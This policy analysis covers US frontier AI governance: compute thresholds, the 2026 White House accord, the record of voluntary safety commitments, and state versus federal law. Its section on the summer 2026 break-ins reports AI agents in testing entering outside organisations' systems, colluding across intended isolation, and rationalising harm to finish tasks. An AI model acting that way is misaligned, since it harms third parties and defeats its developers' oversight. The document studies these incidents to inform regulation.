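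The cost of a low threshold depends on what developers must do when they cross it. Suppose, using invented figures, that 50 developers a year cross the threshold, each with one model. If each model needed a $500,000 screening test, the total would be $25 million. If each developer instead had to spend $2 million on full compliance, the total would be $100 million, and most of it would be wasted if only a few models were dangerous. A threshold used for screening can be too broad, because a harmless model that crosses it needs only one test.

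Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, was more sceptical. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for thresholds like these to work. Kaplan's figures support her argument against rules that rely on a single fixed number. They are weaker evidence against a wide filter, although one set at 10^26 would have missed most of Anthropic's models that year.

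OpenAI prefers rules based on capability, which is also the idea behind the classified benchmark. Such rules target the danger more directly and don't become outdated when algorithms improve. But someone has to choose the test, and a test can miss an ability that users later discover. The developer also learns the result only after training, which is too late if the harm occurs during training or testing, as it did at Hugging Face.

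The remaining option is to regulate companies by size. SB 53 does this partly through revenue. Dean Ball, who worked on the Action Plan at the White House, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the trigger could be a company's spending on AI research and development. Kaplan's disclosure makes this more attractive, because a spending trigger would cover Anthropic however little computation each Claude model used. It would also cover models that a company uses internally and never sells. It could miss small firms with dangerous models, though a low compute filter or a capability test could catch some of them. Laws could reasonably use company size to decide who must disclose their safety procedures, and capability to decide which models need the strictest precautions.

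### The accord

The White House accord of September 2026 covers only the six companies whose leaders signed it, and uses none of these tests. Microsoft and Amazon also train large models, but the accord doesn't cover them.

The accord goes further than the June order in one respect. The first of its four layers requires companies to monitor their models' abilities and alignment (whether the models pursue the goals their developers intend) "during training and deployment". Companies must also make sure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). These requirements apply before release, which is when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The June order's 30 days would have begun too late to prevent the attack.

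The second layer is an internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems, and the third is an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". The company decides what the controls are intended to do, so if a developer designed its monitoring system to check one conversation in a million, an auditor could truthfully certify that it was operating as intended. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects more generally in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

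The fourth layer is a committee of independent directors that receives the auditor's reports. The committee is a real check because directors can dismiss a chief executive. But directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, and none of the four layers sends the findings to the government or the public. The reporting duty in Biden's executive order would have given test results to officials, though not necessarily to the public.

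In October the administration's new AI task force told developers to report incidents in which their models went rogue, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". This moved the administration closer to asking for disclosure, but the accord gives the task force no penalty to impose.

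The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies and the White House published some. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The White House statement says only that each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by 31 January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

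Dates make broken promises easier to notice. But the auditors start a month before the standards are in place, and they have no deadline to finish. Starting early could be useful if they help write demanding standards, but it could also let a company hire its auditor and then decide what the auditor will check. Companies may not keep these promises, and a company could keep all of them without making its models much safer.

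### "A start" or enough

David Sacks treated the accord as a success because the companies were "accepting responsibility". He had set out his reasoning two weeks earlier, after Amodei called for slower progress. In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they want to and to stop asking for anything in return. He wants to discipline developers through product liability and opposes a system of government approval. He also told CBS that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

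This position is more coherent than his opponents sometimes allow. A developer knows its own models better than any official and decides when to train and release them. An approval system would give politicians power over a technology that people use to speak and publish, and the largest companies would probably learn to work it better than their rivals. Executives who sincerely believe their next model is dangerous can delay it without permission. The accord requires them to put somebody in charge of safety, and they face lawsuits if they are careless.

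The accord adds nothing to companies' liability, and a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. The competitive pressure that developers describe also makes it hard for a company to follow Sacks's advice to slow down on its own.

Amodei signed the same text and called it "a start". He was already asking for compulsory tests and a government power to block models, so he saw the accord as useful mainly because it let companies begin building controls while Congress argued. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company. Sam Altman later called the accord "much better than nothing" and said more would be needed (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start*).

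Critics on the left were harsher. They warned that self-regulation would not prevent disastrous mistakes, as Walker (2026) reports in *Trump Rejects AI Regulation as Tech CEOs Sign Voluntary "Self-Policing" Accord*. Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) quotes one critic in its headline. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), explains the accord and introduces Team Human, a movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

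Mascellino notes that the accord allows its measures to become "laws or regulations" eventually, and that the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Amodei can cite the first provision in support of his position, and Sacks the second. Their disagreement will matter in practice if the standards due on 31 January are weak. Sacks would leave customers and courts to punish the companies responsible, while Amodei would want a regulator that could order them to improve.

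## Whether voluntary commitments hold

The White House accord depends on six companies keeping their word. Supporters of a law expect companies to abandon such promises once keeping them becomes expensive. The record of safety promises made to governments since July 2023 suggests that the largest developers keep many of the less expensive ones but have backed away from the most expensive, the promise to stop development.

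### The 2023 promises to the White House

The companies that signed the 2023 commitments made eight promises, including to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights from theft and reward outsiders who reported flaws. The promises were to last until regulations on the same issues took effect.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the promises' wording. A company earned a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. They used evidence up to 31 December 2024.

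The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored 13%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, a serious weakness because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their summary and 23% in their results. The figures differ because Palantir, a data analysis company, gets zero in their text and full marks in their table. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%, and only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government.

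All 16 companies published what their models could do, which also advertises the models. At most two showed that they had a programme to catch employees who might steal a model, and customers rarely see such programmes.

A zero means the researchers found no public proof, so it doesn't show that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight promises was about publishing information, and a company has good reason not to describe its security in detail. But Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company met each of the security indicators, so others could probably disclose more.

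The scores can also be too generous. Meta earned the child-protection point by working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A point also doesn't show that the commitment changed what the company did. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first companies to sign scored better because their business practices already fitted the commitments.

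Supporters of self-regulation can fairly say that the companies building the most capable models scored well above average without any threat of a penalty. But the White House created no way to monitor the promises, so four researchers needed hundreds of company documents to produce even this estimate. The scores are also nearly two years old. Since then, SB 53 has legally required the largest developers to keep some of their promises, including publishing how they manage severe risks.

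### The Seoul promises

Twenty companies eventually signed the commitments from the May 2024 summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework setting out how much risk it will accept from a model and what it will do if a model reaches that limit. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below its limit.

Eight of the 20 signatories, including all three from China, had not published a framework by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

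Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they accept may be natural in such a young field. More damagingly, they found that the wording is often too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. As a result, nobody can calculate a figure for the Seoul commitments like the 53% for the White House ones.

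*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (May 2025) proposes that developers hire independent reviewers to check whether they follow their own frameworks. When it was published, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had promised to commission such reviews. A company with an undemanding framework would pass easily, which is also a weakness of the accord's audits.

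### What happened to the promise to stop

The latest broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July and based on evidence up to 3 June. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey of the companies. The table shows the institute's grades beside the White House scores.

| Company | White House score, evidence to December 2024 | Index grade, December 2025 | Index grade, July 2026 |
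|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | C+ | C |
| Google (the index grades Google DeepMind) | 77% | C | C |
| Meta | 67% | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | D− | D− |
| xAI | Did not sign | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | D | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | Not graded | F |

The grades and the percentages measure different things. The experts graded companies against their own idea of good practice, and each chose how much weight to give each indicator, so a company can get an F without having broken a promise. The institute also campaigns for strict rules, and the panel included the president of Encode, another campaign group. The grades are therefore less useful than the index's reports of changes in company policy, which readers can check against the policies themselves.

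Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a dangerous limit. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

Companies usually answer that pausing alone only helps less careful rivals. That may be right, but it was just as true when they made the pledges. If a promise to stop lapses whenever competitors carry on, it is unlikely to take effect during a race, when it would matter most.

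Over the same period, as American and European legal deadlines approached, the four companies and xAI published fuller versions of the safety frameworks that the law was about to require, while pledges it did not require got weaker. Supporters of binding rules would predict this pattern, but it doesn't prove that the law caused the improvement. Mistral, a French company subject to the EU AI Act, came last. Mistral and Z.ai had signed up in Seoul, and two years later the reviewers were still urging them to publish a full framework.

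### The break-ins of summer 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face also tested company promises. OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July, about a week after the agents' activity died down. It then let two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work at its offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated with each other. Once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the agents active in the group quickly joined it. They recognised that it was unethical and outside their task, but wanted to help the others.

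Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases in which the company's models had entered outside organisations' systems. Five days later, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in its own testing of an Anthropic model.

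Anthropic at first treated its three cases mainly as operational failures, because the models had regularly described the real internet as a simulation. In September, it said it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. On closer analysis, it found that the models had explained away evidence that the systems were real and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task. It also found a fourth case, from January, that its first search had missed. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not shown how serious the problem was.

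People who trust self-regulation can make a good case from these events. OpenAI let investigators in without a regulator's order, and METR took no payment. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and urged other developers to do the same. It later widened the search to about 481 million records and published a correction that made its models look worse. A company that expected a fine for each case might have searched less thoroughly. Anthropic also signed an agreement giving METR wide access for at least eight weeks. In a simulated test based on the incidents, Anthropic's newer models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for the worst earlier model.

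Critics can reply that promises did nothing to prevent the break-ins. OpenAI and Anthropic had both promised in 2023 to test their models' hacking abilities, and the break-ins happened during such tests. None of Wang and colleagues' 30 indicators requires a company to isolate its tests from the outside world, so a developer could keep its promise to test while its models attacked other people's systems. The September accord does cover unintended hacking, but the companies signed it after the break-ins.

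The disclosure was also incomplete. METR's investigation focused on a single week and did not cover earlier incidents during training or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published account, although the investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months and should establish whether particular training runs caused the behaviour.

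The companies' record is much better on disclosure than on prevention. But they disclosed voluntarily, and OpenAI set the terms of access. The public cannot tell whether a developer that reports no incidents had none or never looked. A law could require every developer to look for incidents and report them, including developers that would not do so voluntarily.

It is less clear that law would prevent such incidents. SB 53 and the EU AI Act already applied to frontier developers in July 2026, and neither stopped the break-ins. Anthropic believes its cases would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. A legal duty to isolate tests would not have ruled out the faulty setup, but it could have given an inspector a reason to check for it beforehand.

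### Slowing down by choice

On 30 November Anthropic put off training its next model, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Critics had doubted that a leading developer would do this. The delay affects pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and will last at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says in a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* that the company wanted better protection for the model's weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Weight security was the weakest area in the White House scores two years earlier, and Anthropic was among the best performers.

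Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland also gives estimates for a different measure, a waiting period before a company uses each new frontier model to help develop the next. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei wants a law to require 60 to 90 days.

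| Measure | What it postpones | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months |
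| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |

The group's model simulates a feedback loop in which researchers, computing power and existing AI systems produce better methods, which produce more capable AI, which speeds up research. Delaying one training run leaves most of this loop intact. Anthropic's researchers keep finding improvements in November and December, and the run that starts in January can use them. The company mainly loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers in the meantime. If the new model would have made research 6% faster (an invented figure), going without it for 42 days would set research back by about two and a half days.

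Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because Anthropic may lose six weeks of sales from a new model while its research falls only a few days behind.

Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. It would be further off if researchers learn a lot from the large training runs themselves, because they can't learn those lessons by working on something else. The estimate also assumes that Anthropic's other research continues as before, but one reader of Amodei's essay noted that the company was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds similarly modest effects, including a 37-day delay from a 14-day wait. But it uses the AI Futures Project's model and measures the time until superintelligence, so its result is not independent confirmation.

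More importantly, the estimate measures time, not the value of what Anthropic said it wanted to do with that time. If six weeks of security work stopped a thief from taking the weights, the delay would have been worthwhile even if it didn't slow AI progress at all.

Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown, and considers Anthropic's measures helpful but too small. Häggström's (2026) *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* is much harsher. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and says Amodei is offering to slow to 85.

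The delay is evidence in favour of self-regulation, because Anthropic made a real sacrifice that nobody required. But Anthropic chose the safety standard and the length of the delay, and it will decide whether it has met the standard. By June it had already weakened its general pledge to pause, so the public has to rely on the company making a similar choice next time.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on limits to how well their models predict text, measured by perplexity, and not go past them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but warn that a company could manipulate the measure. For example, a model that never produced the letter Z would score infinitely badly on ordinary text but might still be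 extremely capable. They conclude that the limits would need either good faith from the companies or competent outside auditors. Research left unused because of the limits would also accumulate, so a company that broke the agreement could catch up quickly.

### The chemical industry's experience

Economists have measured self-regulation more thoroughly in the chemical industry than in AI. After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies set up a programme called Responsible Care. Members promised to improve safety and reduce pollution, but for years the programme had no outside inspections and no real penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger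 estimated in 2013 that the programme had raised members' pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% compared with similar plants outside it.

But in another study that year, the same two economists found that the programme had cut accidents at members' plants by more than two-thirds. One likely reason is that an explosion hurts the company that causes it and the whole industry's reputation, while a slow rise in emissions is easy to overlook. AI developers may have a similar incentive to prevent a public disaster, but less incentive to fix weaknesses that nobody outside the company can see, such as poor protection of model weights.

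The comparison has limits. Economists had enough chemical plants and accidents to compare members with non-members, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, and the worst AI accident might be the first large one. The pollution studies also depended on a 1986 law that made American plants report their toxic emissions, whether or not their owners had joined the programme. Wang and colleagues had no such data, so they had to score AI companies on what the companies chose to publish.

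## Whether federal law should override state law

Congress has not passed a law that imposes duties on frontier developers concerning catastrophic risk. Only California, New York and, since mid-2026, Illinois have done so. Most companies want a federal law that replaces these state laws, while most campaign groups want one that adds to them.

Some federal laws set a floor that states may exceed, such as the minimum wage. Others set a ceiling, such as the fuel-economy law that bars states from setting their own mileage standards for cars. People who favour preempting state AI laws nearly always mean a ceiling, but they disagree about how many subjects it should cover and what federal duties, if any, should replace the state ones.

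### How three states came to regulate frontier models

California's SB 1047, the 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener, was much stricter than anything a state has since enacted. It would have required annual outside audits and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and fines for later violations 30%, according to *California's SB 53*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank.

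Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill because they thought companies would not take enough care without a legal duty. Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and former House speaker Nancy Pelosi opposed it. Part of OpenAI's objection was that the federal government, rather than the states, should handle the national security risks of frontier models. Developers of open-weight models feared liability for what other people did with their models.

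Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He asked for better evidence and objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, which also singles out the largest models but requires no audits, gives companies 15 days to report an incident and caps fines at $1 million per violation. Before he signed, the law firm Fisher Phillips reported that analysts thought the new bill stood a better chance because it replaced engineering requirements with disclosure (*California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*). Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Andreessen Horowitz still objected, mainly because it wanted Congress to make any rules on how companies develop models.

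New York's RAISE Act changed even more on its way into law. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. New York governors can demand changes to a bill before signing it, and Kathy Hochul signed this one on 19 December 2025 after legislators agreed to drop the prohibition, cut the fines by 90% and adopt California's definitions. *The new frontier*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, calls this a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect", in which other states follow California.

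The amendments became law in March 2026, and enforcement starts in January 2027. They gave developers much of what they had asked for and removed the only provision in either state's law that would have kept a dangerous model off the market.

Illinois then copied most of the shared text and added independent audits. From 2028, the largest developers must hire an auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law's requirements for safety frameworks, according to the accounting firm KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026).

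### Attempts to stop the states

The freeze that the Senate rejected in July 2025 would have barred states for ten years from enforcing almost any law aimed at AI. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, championed it, and its supporters argued that Congress needed time to write a national law before 50 legislatures wrote their own. Negotiators offered to shorten the freeze to five years, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts, but the Senate still rejected it.

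Much of the opposition came from Republicans. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect children online and to protect musicians from AI voice cloning, and her state already had a law on cloned voices. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, also objected. In the 99–1 vote, senators were voting on a freeze that put no federal rules in place of the state ones. The vote is often quoted as a verdict on preemption, but some of the senators have since backed preemption as part of a larger deal.

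That autumn the White House tried again to block state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill, but Republicans in Congress removed the provision (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*). Days later, Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws. David Sacks and the large investors welcomed it. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that an executive order cannot preempt a state legislature.

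In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a federal statute. It said states should keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, their zoning power over data centres and control of their own use of AI. But they should not regulate AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

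Without a federal statute, the administration has to persuade judges that a state law is already invalid. Its most obvious argument is the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine courts use to strike down state laws that discriminate against businesses from other states or burden trade between states too heavily. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* suggests that New York's law is more likely than SB 53 to survive such a case, because it covers only models developed or operated at least partly in New York. SB 53 has no such limit in its text. In practice the difference may be small, since people in New York use every major American model.

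A 2023 Supreme Court ruling helps the states. The Court upheld a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in tight pens, although nearly all the farms were in other states. A state law is therefore not invalid just because it changes how companies elsewhere work. In August 2026, KPMG wrote that it was still unclear whether anyone would challenge the three frontier laws under Trump's order. The xAI lawsuit over Colorado's discrimination law would not directly decide whether SB 53 is valid.

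### SB 53 and the RAISE Act, duty by duty

The table compares the two laws as they now stand. It draws on the Future of Privacy Forum's analysis, KPMG's comparison and a guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A "large" developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue and has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

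| Subject | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | How they relate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers above 10^26 operations; extra duties for large ones | The same, except that universities doing research are exempt | Same |
| Published safety framework | Large developers; reviewed yearly | Same | Same |
| Published report on each new model | All covered developers; large ones add risk assessments | Same | Same |
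| Risks from a company's internal use of its models | Large developers send the state a summary every three months | Same | Same |
| Incident with imminent danger to life | Report within 24 hours | Report within 24 hours | Same |
| Other critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | New York is stricter |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | California only |
| Registration with ownership details, plus a fee | No | Large developers, renewed every two years | New York only |
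| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | New York is stricter |

None of these nine rows contains a conflict, where obeying one law means breaking the other. Five contain duplication, and a company can satisfy both states by posting the same framework and the same model report. A developer that reports every incident to both states within 72 hours meets both deadlines, although it will sometimes have to report before it fully understands what happened. The whistleblower and registration duties add work in one state without affecting the other.

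SB 53 and the RAISE Act also let a developer meet its incident-reporting duties by following a federal requirement that the state has accepted as at least as strict. If a suitable federal requirement existed, this would remove some of the duplication without preemption.

### What a patchwork would cost

The word "patchwork" covers two complaints, one about paperwork and one about power.

The cost of complying with state laws depends more on how much the laws differ than on how many there are. In a hypothetical example, the first state's law costs a developer $2 million a year, and each further state that copies it adds $100,000 in filings. Fifty matching laws would cost $6.9 million a year, or about 1.4% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold. If every state required a different framework, each costing $2 million, the total would be $100 million, or 20% of revenue.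 The industry's fear of conflicting requirements is reasonable, but so far frontier laws have become more alike. The legislative tracking firm MultiState (2025) had predicted that aligning the New York and California laws would help answer the criticism that state regulation is a patchwork.

The number of proposed state bills, which companies cite, is also a poor measure of what any company has to obey. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and the National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 measures that passed. Just two of those, SB 53 and RAISE, require frontier developers to address catastrophic risk. Illinois brought the total to three. Most of the others covered faked images, chatbots, state agencies' use of AI and similar subjects, though some of them apply to OpenAI or Google as sellers of a chatbot.

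The complaint that one state gains power over the others is harder to answer. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state can end up setting the rule for everyone. If New York had kept its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, a company might have held a model back nationwide, and people in Texas would have had no vote on the legislators responsible. This would be true even if state laws never conflicted. New York could reply that the company is free to sell the model in other states, much as American firms sometimes delay products in Europe but sell them elsewhere. But the decision to release a model with national security implications seems better suited to the national government, provided it is willing to decide. Disclosure rules are different, because publishing a framework to comply with California law does not harm people in Texas.

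The main House bill would override state laws on frontier AI, which barely differ from one another, but leave state laws on the use of AI in place. State laws differ most on hiring, lending and chatbots, where legislators define the covered systems and the required notices in different ways. Those differences affect many small companies. The bill may be the right political compromise, but it would do little about the patchwork of state laws that businesses most often describe.

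### Laboratories

Defenders of state law often cite Justice Louis Brandeis's idea that a state can serve as a laboratory, trying out a policy without risk to the rest of the country. Recent state AI legislation provides some evidence for this. After SB 1047 failed, California tried a milder design in SB 53, New York adopted most of it, and Illinois added audits. Virginia has ordered a study of licensed private evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI notes that parts of a 2026 federal draft copied SB 53 almost word for word (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026).

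Legislators have read and copied each other's bills, but that doesn't show the bills work. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, New York has not begun enforcing its law, and Illinois's first audits are more than a year away. The first public summaries of incident reports are due in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The two defences of state law also conflict. The more closely states align their laws, the weaker the complaint about a patchwork becomes, but the less anyone can learn by comparing them.

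Bullock points out that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare framework that describes its precautions in general terms, and California has no realistic way to demand more. A disclosure law without a minimum standard therefore lets a company disclose very little. The 2026 federal draft would have let the Commerce Department set a "minimum quality" for these documents, a provision Congress could have based on California's experience.

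Bullock thinks states lack the staff and expertise to run a demanding system. In Illinois the developers pay the auditors, and the law gives the state no explicit power to write detailed rules for them. He expects the same race towards easy audits that he later predicted under Anthropic's draft bill. A federal agency could license auditors and revoke the licences of bad ones. He also argues that only the federal government could manage AI if it becomes a serious national security problem, and that the government should start building expertise now because that takes years. This is a good case for a federal law but a weaker one for preemption, since federal officials can gain experience while the state laws remain in force.

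### A backstop with gaps

Another defence of state regulation is that Congress might not act. That concern has proved justified. If the 2025 freeze on state AI laws had passed, American frontier developers would have had no statutory duty in 2026 to publish a safety framework or report an incident.

But the state laws offer only limited protection, as the break-in at Hugging Face shows. Under all three, a loss of control over a model generally counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes actual harm, such as death or injury. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get round controls. OpenAI's agents injured nobody, so the state laws probably did not require a report unless the agents' behaviour met the test for deception. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the federal draft of June 2026 did not require actual harm, though it left out deception. Congress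 was therefore considering a law whose reporting requirement was, in one important respect, broader than those in the state laws it would replace.

### The House bills

The Great American AI Act, the June discussion draft, would ban state laws "specifically regulating" model development for three years. Unlike the 2025 freeze, it offers states something in return. Congress would adopt duties modelled on the state laws, license the auditors and give CAISI, the government's testing centre, $100 million a year. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

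Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but concluded that it would do more harm than good as written. Like the campaigners who signed a letter against it, he feared that its ban on state laws would reach too far. The draft's phrase "specifically regulating" appears in no existing preemption law, so nobody could predict whether courts would apply the ban to, for example, a child-safety law that required changes to a chatbot's training. Bullock would accept what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which Congress overrides state audit, transparency and incident rules and replaces each with a stronger federal version.

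The FRONTIER Act, Obernolte and Trahan's July bill, came much closer to that. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill would override state law only on the subjects it covers, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws it targets. Laws protecting minors and laws on how people use AI would remain in force. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill an imperfect first step.

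The bill would also do things that no state law does. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable 90-day periods. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day. No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds, which might prevent a repeat of the export controls that officials improvised against Anthropic in June.

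It would cover a different set of developers than the state laws do. The main duties would apply to frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A laboratory with $100 million in sales that met the spending threshold would face these duties for the first time. A developer with $600 million in sales that had spent only $500 million on development would no longer have duties that it now has in California.

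Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the exchange because the override would begin immediately, although the federal audit market would take years to set up, and because the override would never expire. A simple solution to the first problem is to let each state duty lapse only when the matching federal one takes effect. The second involves a trade-off, since a permanent override gives companies certainty but would prevent states from stepping in if Commerce enforced the law badly. An expiry date like the June draft's would at least force Congress to reconsider the override.

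ARI also complained that the bill lets developers decide whether to release a risky model by weighing its benefits against the danger. Licensed evaluators would check that judgement at companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in development spending. Even then, the government could step in only if the risk was imminent.

### The Senate proposals

Cruz, Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Majority Leader John Thune led the Senate talks on a duty of care and a power to block models. A company could have challenged a block in federal court. Stan reports that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. The negotiators published no text, so state officials could not tell which of their laws the draft would override.

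Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, publicly raised concerns on 9 September (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz said that he was frustrated and that the committee could not take up a bill until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cantwell issued her own plan a month after raising her concerns.

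Two other Senate bills focused on testing. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, want a federal programme to assess and monitor advanced AI systems. After the summer's break-ins, they asked Senate leaders for a vote, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before the election and warned against stifling innovation.

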